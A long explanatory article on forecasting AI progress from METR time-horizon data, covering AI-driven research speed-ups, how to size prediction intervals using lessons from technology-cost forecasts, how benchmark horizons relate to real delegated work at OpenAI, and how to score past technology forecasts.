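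The measurement could also be wrong. Applying the same 80% share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2- to 2.4-fold, and 1.2 might have been quite an ordinary result under a model that gave 1.7 a small chance. Suppose the model's median was 1.2, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and a forecaster treats 1.2 to 2.4 as an 80% interval for the measurement. Weighting the two estimates by their precision on the log scale gives about 1.36. A forecaster who has lost confidence in the model should end up closer to 1.7, but should adopt 1.7 itself only if they give the model no weight.

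Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the METR report "suspiciously asymmetric" and notes that the report provides no evidence on whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon outperform experts in other fields. Lifland and colleagues gave that a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. They estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. However, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%.

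Forecasters who expected little feedback were wrong too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026. Those figures are at or below the bottom of METR's range, so even someone who doubts the central estimate had reason to raise such a forecast somewhat.

### What to check before forecasting a speed-up

A forecast of acceleration needs a mechanism by which the output raises the growth rate of its own inputs. A forecaster can write this mechanism as a formula, like the one with λ and β, and calculate how much each doubling would shorten the next. A recent period of steep growth is not enough evidence of acceleration, because a one-time jump, a change in the mix of companies, or a shift to a higher but constant growth rate can also produce one.

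If AI is already speeding up AI research, progress should accelerate some time after researchers start using better AI, and the acceleration should be measurable without relying on their own estimates. Developers with the best internal models should also benefit most. Tadepalli counts Google DeepMind's return to the frontier in late 2026 as evidence against a strong feedback effect, since its internal models had seemed weaker than its rivals'. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

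Speeding up one kind of work can raise total output by much less if other work is a bottleneck. A commenter on a post by Kwa about Anthropic's researchers considered a case in which half of the work is coding and the rest is a strict bottleneck. Even infinitely fast coding would then only double output, and coding ten times as fast would raise it 1.8-fold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cost is one possible bottleneck. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that AI use by the company's heaviest users among its researchers doubled in five weeks, to $7,500 a day at public prices. Five more doublings at that pace would take six months and bring the figure to $240,000 a day.

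Finally, forecasters can rerun the forecast with the feedback switched off. In one version of the original AI 2027 model, this delayed Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder by four years, so the date depended mostly on an effect that nobody had yet measured. The November 2026 forecasts depend less on that effect. Extending research taste at its recent pace, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027, only five to seven months after the full model's date of February. Most of the change since August therefore comes from the faster pace that METR reported, and a forecaster who doubts the 2027 dates should first check whether that pace is real and will last.

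## Working out how wide the forecast range should be

A forecast of next year's time horizon needs a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Many forecasters set its width by how closely their line fits past data, which usually makes it too narrow, especially for distant dates. Economists who study the cost of technologies have tested a better method on decades of price records.

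### Why a close fit doesn't mean a small forecast error

Suppose that the time horizon grew by 0.9, 1.4, 2.4, 1.3, 2.2 and 1.8 doublings in six successive half-years and ended at the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. These steps are invented, but their average matches the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. A straight line through the seven values on a log scale accounts for 99% of the variation (R² = 0.99). The residuals, or gaps between the values and the line, have a standard deviation of 0.43 doublings. If future values scattered around the line in the same way, 80% of them would fall within 1.28 standard deviations of it. The 80% forecast range would then extend 0.55 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5, in each direction, whether the forecast is for next month or for 2036.

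R² compares the residuals with the total variation in the data, so almost any series that has grown a lot has a high R². If the data are spread evenly over 12 doublings and the residuals have a standard deviation of half a doubling, R² is 0.98. With the same residuals but only two doublings of growth, R² is 0.57.

Residuals also understate forecast errors because the line is fitted to make the residuals as small as possible. The slope is an estimate too, and an error in the slope throws the forecast off more the further the line extends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite several studies in which ranges calculated from residuals were too narrow.

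*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports another warning sign in regressions of cost on total past production. For about half of its 51 technologies, the Durbin-Watson statistic was lower than R². This statistic is about 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they stay on one side of the line for long stretches. A value below R² suggests that the regression may be spurious, meaning that the two series look closely related only because both keep drifting in one direction.

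### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Farmer and Lafond compared two models of a steadily improving technology. Both describe y, the logarithm of its cost. The usual regression model is

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

where μ is the trend per time step and eₜ is a random error that affects only step t. If a technology gets ahead of its trend one year, this model expects it to be back near the line the next. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

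yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each value is the previous one plus the drift μ and a random shock nₜ. The series has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line, so every shock remains in all later values.

Some surprises in AI progress have lasting effects, as reasoning training did because developers kept using it. Others, such as a lucky test result, affect only one measurement. The random walk is the safer choice for a forecast range because it allows for lasting surprises.

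To forecast with it, take the latest value and add the average past change for each future step. The variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the shocks in one step, τ is the number of steps ahead, and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks. Each adds K² to the variance, so τ of them add K²τ. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which has a variance of K²/m. The same error repeats at every step, so over τ steps it adds K²τ²/m. The two terms are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back.

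This formula assumes that K is known. Forecasters usually estimate it from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution (m − 1 degrees of freedom), which gives extreme outcomes more probability. With six past changes, the 80% range extends 1.48 standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.28.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

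To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polyester. They kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. For each one, they repeatedly took six years of data, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

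The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. They allowed for it by letting part of each shock carry over into the next step:

nₜ = vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

The v terms are independent, and θ sets how much carries over. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors across the whole 20 years. For forecasts many steps ahead from long records, Lafond and colleagues give a simple correction, which multiplies the variance by

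(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

At θ = 0.63, the variance rises 1.9-fold, which widens the range by 38% on the log scale. But when Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from each technology's record, the average was about 0.25, which would widen the range by 21%. The higher value of θ may partly compensate for other faults in the model.

The assumption of steady exponential improvement held up well in these tests. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias, although progress was slightly slower than longer forecasts predicted. Errors shrank as the researchers used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that most growth rates were fairly stable. Some technologies changed pace, and the results include their errors.

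The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, and a forecaster at the time would not have had that record. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty their method allows. Panel prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, and continuing that trend would have cut them by more than 80% between 2013 and 2030. They still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

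### Time or production

The method extends a trend over time, as Moore's law does. An older rule, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture, relates cost to production experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

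Wright's law has only a small advantage. Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 technologies and found them almost equally accurate, even though the Wright's law forecasts used the true future production figures. This is because production usually grows exponentially, and adding it up over many years smooths out its fluctuations. Total production then rises so steadily that forecasting from it is much like forecasting from the date. For solar panels, the logarithm of total production grew by 0.318 a year, and each unit of that growth lowered the logarithm of the price by 0.380. Multiplying these gives a yearly fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of the price, the same as the measured trend over time.

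The laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* uses this difference to forecast the cost of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers for a given amount of deployment. A forecaster who expects AI developers' compute to grow more slowly could similarly forecast capability from compute. But as long as compute grows steadily, past data can hardly show whether capability depends on compute or on something else that has improved over time. Lafond and colleagues likewise note that the correlation between cost and production is well established but does not prove that producing more makes a technology cheaper.

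### Expert forecasts of technology costs

Another way to set a range is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' earlier probability estimates, produced forecasts from the same period with models that use Moore's or Wright's law, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges better captured the actual costs. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

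All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, a research centre involved in the study, notes that governments relying on such forecasts may overestimate the cost of limiting climate change. Experts can also overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were about three times too low for several decades. They recommend using experts and models side by side.

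Experts may do better with questions about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customization they needed. The researchers used the answers to estimate how fast costs would fall, based on technologies with similar traits. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. That is encouraging, although very wide ranges would also overlap.

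### A forecast from November 2026

The invented half-yearly changes average 1.67 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.57, which serves as K. A year has two half-yearly steps, so the central forecast rises from 27 hours to 27 · 2^3.33, or about 270 hours, after one year and to about 2,700 hours after two.

The variance for one year ahead is 0.57² · (2 + 4/6), or 0.87, and its square root is 0.93 doublings. Multiplying that by 1.28 gives an 80% range of 1.19 doublings, or a factor of 2.3, in each direction. The same steps for two years give 1.89 doublings, or a factor of 3.7. The table compares these ranges with narrower and wider ones around the same central forecasts.

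| Method | Hours after one year | Hours after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals only | 190 to 400 | 1,900 to 4,000 |
| Regression, allowing for an uncertain slope | 160 to 470 | 1,450 to 5,200 |
| Random walk, K known to be 0.57 | 120 to 620 | 750 to 10,000 |
| Random walk, K estimated from six changes | 105 to 700 | 600 to 12,000 |
| The same with θ = 0.63 | 90 to 840 | 400 to 19,000 |

The first and last rows use the same seven data points, but for two years ahead, the top of the range is about twice the bottom in the first row and nearly 50 times the bottom in the last. The last row uses Farmer and Lafond's full formula, which widens short forecasts less than the simple correction does. It may still widen the range too much, because some of the autocorrelation in their data probably comes from averaging prices over each year, and time horizons aren't averaged that way.

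K is itself uncertain because it is estimated from only six changes. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.57 is compatible with a true value from 0.36 to 1.4. Data on other technologies suggest that 0.57 could be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improved more erratically, and one of their fitted curves implies a K of about 0.94 per half-year for something that improves tenfold a year. If K is treated as known at that value, the one-year range widens to between 70 and 1,070 hours. But the fastest-improving technology in their data, DNA sequencing, became only 2.3 times cheaper a year, so this value of K comes from extrapolating the curve far beyond the data.

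The central forecast is also open to question. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from the same period as the noise. On METR's revised tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Growing from there to 27 hours in three years takes 8.8 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. Using that rate lowers the one-year forecast from 270 hours to about 205.

These central figures are medians. The averages are higher because the range is symmetrical only on a log scale. With K known, the two-year average is about 4,600 hours and the median is 2,700, so a forecaster who reports one as the other introduces a large error.

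### Giving weight to rival models

The formula assumes that the drift stays constant, so it gives almost no chance of growth returning to the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. That growth rate is 3.5 standard errors below the average of the six invented changes. A forecaster who considers a return plausible has to add it as a separate model, which gives central forecasts of about 90 hours after one year and 290 after two.

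Forecasters outside AI also need more than one model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolyzers that make hydrogen from water, found that reasonable models could give very different cost projections even with the same assumed learning rate.

To combine two models, give each a weight and average the probabilities:

P(horizon below h) = w · P₁(horizon below h) + (1 − w) · P₂(horizon below h)

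Here w is the weight on the first model, and P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities. The ends of the 80% range are the values of h at which the combined probability is 10% and 90%. Suppose the 3.6-month model has a weight of 75% and the seven-month model 25%, both with K estimated. The range after one year is then 60 to 620 hours, with a median of about 220. After two years it is 180 to 10,000 hours, with a median of about 1,800. Equal weights would change the one-year range moderately, to between 45 and 520 hours.

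Averaging the two central forecasts and then putting one model's range around the result makes the range too narrow, because it ignores the disagreement between the models. With weights of 75% and 25%, this method gives 80 to 530 hours after one year. If the central forecasts are d doublings apart and one model has weight w, the disagreement adds w(1 − w)d² to the variance. The gap grows from 1.6 doublings after one year to 3.2 after two, so this added variance quadruples.

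A forecaster who takes faster-than-exponential growth seriously should also include it in the forecast and give it a weight. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon reaches about 390 hours after one year and 37,000 after two. Moving ten percentage points of weight to this model from the one with a constant 3.6-month doubling time raises the top of the two-year range from 10,000 to 22,000 hours and hardly changes the bottom.

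The March 2025 hindcast starts from a one-hour horizon. With the same illustrative noise, treated as known, the seven-month model alone gives an 80% range of 2.3 to 23 hours for November 2026, just missing the actual 27 hours. An equal mixture of the seven-month and four-month models gives 3.3 to 70 hours, which contains the outcome. But the top of that range is 21 times the bottom, so this one success is weak evidence that the width is right.

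### Why a range of dates is lopsided

Many forecasts ask when the horizon will reach a threshold. The chance that it has done so by a given date is roughly the chance that the horizon is above the threshold on that date, so the same models can answer both questions. For a threshold of 2,000 hours, about one working year for a person, they give these waits from November 2026:

| Model | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
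|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-month doubling only | 16 months | 22 months | 32 months |
| 75% on 3.6 months, 25% on seven months | 17 months | 24 months | 50 months |

Even with a single model, the late end of the range is further from the median than the early end. The wait is the number of doublings remaining divided by the doubling rate, so a slower rate lengthens it more than an equally faster rate shortens it. At 1.67 doublings per half-year, a threshold 6.2 doublings away takes 22 months to reach. Adding half a doubling per half-year shortens the wait by five months, while subtracting the same amount lengthens it by ten.

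Adding the slower model moves the early end of the range by only one month but the late end by 18. A statement such as "22 months, give or take eight" doesn't show this difference, so forecasters should give the early, middle and late dates separately.

### Where AI data do not fit the method

AI series are much shorter than most of the cost records. In METR's original data, the record horizon grew by 0.1, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.7 doublings in the four half-years between November 2023 and November 2025. The standard deviation of these changes is 0.78. Without the first change, it drops to 0.03, which would put the horizon a year later within a few percent of the trend. That range is too narrow, since measurement error alone is much larger. With a series this short, forecasters do better to take a plausible K from longer series and check how much the range changes with other values.

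The data are also unevenly spaced because developers release models whenever they are ready. A forecaster can carry the last record forward to fill in regular time steps, or keep the actual release dates and assume that the variance of each change is proportional to the time since the previous record. Either way, the series contains only record-setting models, so it can stay level or rise but never fall. Its shocks therefore can't follow a normal distribution exactly.

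Nguyen and Fithian stress that each time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the physical quantity that Moore's law describes. If the 27-hour starting point is as uncertain as METR's (2026) revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which had an upper limit 2.3 times the central figure, that uncertainty would matter more than future shocks for a forecast three months ahead. Over one year, it would widen the range from 120–620 hours to about 100–730. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human completion times widens the intervals for individual horizons by another 14%.

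Measurement error can also make the range too wide over longer periods. If one horizon is measured too high by chance, the change leading up to it looks too large and the next one too small, so the measured changes vary more than true progress does. If each measurement has an independent error of 0.3 doublings, or about 23%, a measured K of 0.57 corresponds to lasting shocks of only 0.38. A forecaster who can estimate the measurement error should subtract twice its variance from K² before projecting the shocks forward, then add the uncertainty in the starting value once.

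## Turning a trend line into a claim about real work

Even a well-judged range for next year's time horizon is only a forecast of test results. But people often treat the date when the line crosses eight hours or a working month as the date when AI can do a day's or a month's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people who share the chart on X often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

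Even on the test itself, it is hard to tell when a model's horizon reaches an eight-hour workday. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its true horizon could have been well short of eight hours or well past it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval spans about a year of growth. A claim about work also depends on how reliable the model has to be, whether anyone can easily check the result, what field the work is in and whether people use the model for it.

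### How often the model has to succeed

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives two horizons for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. With METR's logistic success curve, those two points determine the horizon at any other success rate p:

h(p) = h(50%) · e^(−logit(p)/β)

Here β is the steepness of the curve, about 0.81 for GPT-5 when task length is expressed as a natural logarithm. The last column below shows how long after the 50% horizon each horizon reaches a given length, if all of them double every 3.6 months.

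| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | none |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 9 months |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 14 months |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 19 months |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 29 months |

The bottom three rows extend the curve beyond the two published points. The 99% row is only a rough indication, because a few faulty tasks in the test would change the answer completely.

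The success rate a job needs depends largely on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and they check the AI's attempt and redo the task if it failed. If checking takes c hours and the AI's success rate is p, the expected human time is c + 4(1 − p) hours. With half an hour of checking, a 50% success rate cuts the time from 4 hours to 2.5, and AI saves time at any rate above 12.5%. With 3.5 hours of checking, even an 80% success rate raises the time to 4.3 hours, and AI saves time only above 87.5%. Without checking, errors accumulate. If each task has an 80% chance of success and errors are independent, ten tasks in a row all succeed only 11% of the time.

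### Work that a program cannot mark

Most tasks used to measure the time horizon have answers that a program can check. Developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration in its capability measures may therefore not extend to work that is harder to verify.

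METR's November 2026 update included tasks that need judgement. Models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that models have also improved on the tasks that are hard to score.

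These results are good evidence of a gap but little evidence of how long it will last. "Useful" is an all-or-nothing score, so it can hide progress. If METR's staff had judged 20 evaluations and rejected them all, the true rate of useful ones could still be as high as 14%. A forecaster would need scores from several generations of models on the same judgement tasks to tell whether ability on them is growing more slowly or only started lower.

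Automatic marking can also overstate models' abilities within a single field. METR (2026) considers it plausible that agents can solve many textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading developers use.

### Software and other fields

In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine other benchmarks, using existing data or its own estimates of how long the tasks take people. Horizons for mathematics, science questions and competitive programming were broadly similar to those for METR's own software tasks. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models at the time had poor visual perception. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year.

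Time horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, computer use lags software by 21 to 27 months. If one horizon doubles every four months and the other every 20, the gap keeps growing and no fixed delay converts one forecast into the other. METR found similar growth rates for computer use and software, which supports using a fixed delay between them, but forecasters have no such support for driving.

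All these comparisons assume that human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what workers do. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job estimated how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept the work without edits, counted as success. After more than 60,000 ratings, the fitted curve was

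logit(p) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ T

where T is the human time in minutes. A task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. On GPT-5's curve for METR's tasks, the same step lowers it from 60% to 19%.

With such a flat curve, the time horizon is no longer a useful summary. The formula gives a 50% horizon of 100 hours and an 80% horizon of three seconds. Doubling times become misleading too. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. But each doubling raises the logit of the success rate by only 0.08, so a year at that pace raises a 60% success rate by about eight points. On GPT-5's curve, a year at the same pace would raise the success rate from 60% to 95%.

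These doubling times are unstable. In March, an earlier version of the study by Mertens and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.8 months. That estimate fell by more than a quarter when they added data, while the estimated yearly gain in success rates hardly changed, from 8–11 percentage points to 7.9–10. For work of this kind, a forecaster should extrapolate the success rate rather than the doubling time.

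Some of the flatness may come from the method. Random errors in the workers' time estimates make any real relationship look weaker. Pooling strong and weak models also flattens the curve, although the slope was nearly the same for frontier models from 2023–2024 and from 2025. The slope varied across job families, and in about half of them the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Similarly, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether models could do it on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs.

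Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. They call this an upper bound because it assumes recent progress continues. The projection covers only tasks with a substantial text component for which GPT-4 predicted AI could save at least 10% of the time, so it does not mean that AI could do 88% of all work.

### Being able to do the work and being used for it

People can adopt the same model at very different speeds. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone inside OpenAI used it, but adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. The March version of Mertens and colleagues' study mentions "last mile" costs, the expense of fitting a capable system into a particular job.

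Heavy use doesn't guarantee a matching rise in output either. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that agent use by OpenAI's researchers had risen about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments need computing power as well as code, so a forecast of research output based on agent use would have been far too high.

A more direct approach is to give people the same work and different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Claude Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the task was fixed, the result cannot come from people choosing harder work for the better model. But this was a pilot with one task,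 and a program's running time is easy to measure.

### The dispute over OpenAI's internal data

Developers can see how well their agents handle real requests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. It excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates had generally risen since January, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

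OpenAI's November update counted only tasks that agents finished without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

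Three days after the update, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to attack the best-known AI forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with estimates for the same models, made by converting ECI scores into METR's hours. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from the AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times as long. Naam also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

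We can make a rough check from the published percentages by treating each band as a single task length, its geometric midpoint (2.8 or 5.7 hours), and drawing a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

| Horizon on delegated tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

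The same four percentages show fairly fast growth at 50% success and very little at 80%, because success came to depend less on task length between March and October. Naam's claim that the gap is widening holds at both levels, but much more strongly at 80%. The 80% row is less reliable, however, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

### How much of the gap survives the objections

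**Which tasks people delegate.** OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks grows from 20% to 70%. The overall success rate falls from 50% to 45% even though the agents improved on both kinds of task. The overall rate can also overstate improvement if researchers learn to avoid requests that tend to fail. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in 2026, so delegation was changing fast.

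METR's task lengths measure how long skilled people take when they are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix a small set of issues in METR's code. OpenAI describes its bands only as the time a person would need, without specifying their experience with the project. If the classifier's estimates assume an experienced OpenAI researcher, adjusting for this would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold.

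**Impossible tasks.** Test designers remove tasks that nobody can complete, but real requests include some with missing files, contradictory instructions or ideas that don't work. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the 80% horizon becomes 5.5 times shorter, while the 50% horizon becomes only about 1.5 times shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, an agent can't reach 80% overall at any task length.

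**Converting the ECI into hours.** Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times his central figure for OpenAI. That internal figure must be about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in the rough check. But the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model, 27 hours, was at 50% success. Since 80% horizons tend to be four to six times shorter, the best public model's 80% horizon was probably about five to seven hours, and the ratio of 133 is probably four to six times too high. The 33-fold ratio is more plausible, because 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, which is within that range.

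Anthropic's models might do better on real work than OpenAI's or Google's. That possibility limits how far the result generalises, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark estimates. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's scores are now rising faster than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has not published comparable data on delegated tasks. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's figures should reduce confidence in METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, unless the companies use AI very differently. Outsiders can't settle the question because of the redactions in METR's report.

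The comparison of 79% with 25% is the most reliable, because both figures cover the same company's agents over the same period and use the same classifier. The two kinds of task may differ in length, but on the October curve only a 39-fold difference would explain the gap. We can also be fairly confident that agents at OpenAI completed more long tasks unaided in October than in March, although nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise came from better models.

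Naam is right that hours on METR's chart are not hours of delegated work. At 80% success, the gap could be anywhere from about twofold to 30-fold, depending mostly on whose time the classifier estimates and how many requests are impossible. The AI 2027 ratios combine this gap with a separate forecasting error. If those ratios use the same internal figures as the ratios of 33 and 41, the scenario's horizons were about three times as long as the converted benchmark estimates, and the rest of the difference comes from the move from benchmark tasks to real work.

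### Which level brings which ability

Some forecasters use a threshold in place of data on real work, assuming that AI will be able to do a certain job once its horizon reaches, say, one month. But nobody knows the right threshold in advance. Even Jurkovic and Lifland, who built the AI 2027 timelines model together, disagreed 80-fold about the threshold for a superhuman coder.

People can disagree about whether an ability has already arrived. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention. Both can be true because the definition allows for human direction and does not set a success rate. A forecaster who had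 predicted "AI research interns by late 2026" could therefore count the same evidence as a success or a failure.

### Forecasting the outcome itself

A better procedure starts by defining the real-world outcome precisely enough that data could show whether it has happened. For example, a forecaster might ask when OpenAI's agents will finish 80% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention, measured the same way as in October 2026. The best public model's 80% horizon on the benchmark is probably five to seven hours, which suggests that agents already do this or soon will.

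OpenAI's data give a later date. The success rate rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, or 0.18 a month on the logit scale. Reaching 80% requires a further rise of 2.0 on that scale, which would take 11 months at the same pace, until September 2027. Because this forecast rests on only two measurements, its margin of error should cover at least the following cases. If half of the measured rise came from changes in what researchers delegated, reaching 80% would take 22 months. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, it would take 13 months, and if more than 20% are, the rate will never reach 80%.

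Most kinds of work have no such series, so the forecaster has to combine the benchmark trend with an estimate of how the benchmark relates to the work. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the 50% horizon on delegated research tasks a year ahead. In autumn 2026 the benchmark horizon was 27 hours and the rough estimate for OpenAI's delegated tasks was 2.2 hours, a ratio of 12. If the benchmark trend continues, the benchmark horizon will be about 270 hours after a year. If the ratio stays at 12, the horizon on delegated tasks will be 22 hours. But the ratio was growing, and if it keeps growing at its March-to-October pace, that horizon will be 12 hours. A forecaster who finds both plausible could use 16 hours.

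The forecast range has to include the uncertainty in the link between the benchmark and real work. In the random-walk calculation with known noise, the one-year error in the benchmark trend has a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings. Suppose the link adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, a factor of 2.8. The variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.93² + 1.5²), or 1.76 doublings.

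| Errors included | 80% range for delegated work |
|---|---|
| Benchmark trend only | 7 to 37 hours |
| Benchmark trend and link | 3 to 77 hours |

With these numbers, a perfect forecast of the benchmark would narrow the full range only to 4–60 hours. Halving the error in the link between the benchmark and real work would instead narrow it to 6–46 hours, so data on how agents perform at real work would improve this forecast more than a better fit to METR's chart.

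## Scoring past forecasts and learning from them

A forecaster's hit rate means little without a baseline, which is the score a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. The rule is usually to assume no change or to continue the trend. Being right 45% of the time on hard questions may show more skill than being right 80% of the time on easy ones.

### Retrospective studies of technology forecasts

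In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. The business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

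In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about half. Albright suggests this is because computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to extend. This is plausible, but the sample is small. A hundred forecasts in nine fields is about 11 per field, and nine correct out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 98%.

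Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean they expected about that share to come true. It is harder to say whether 45% was a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were.

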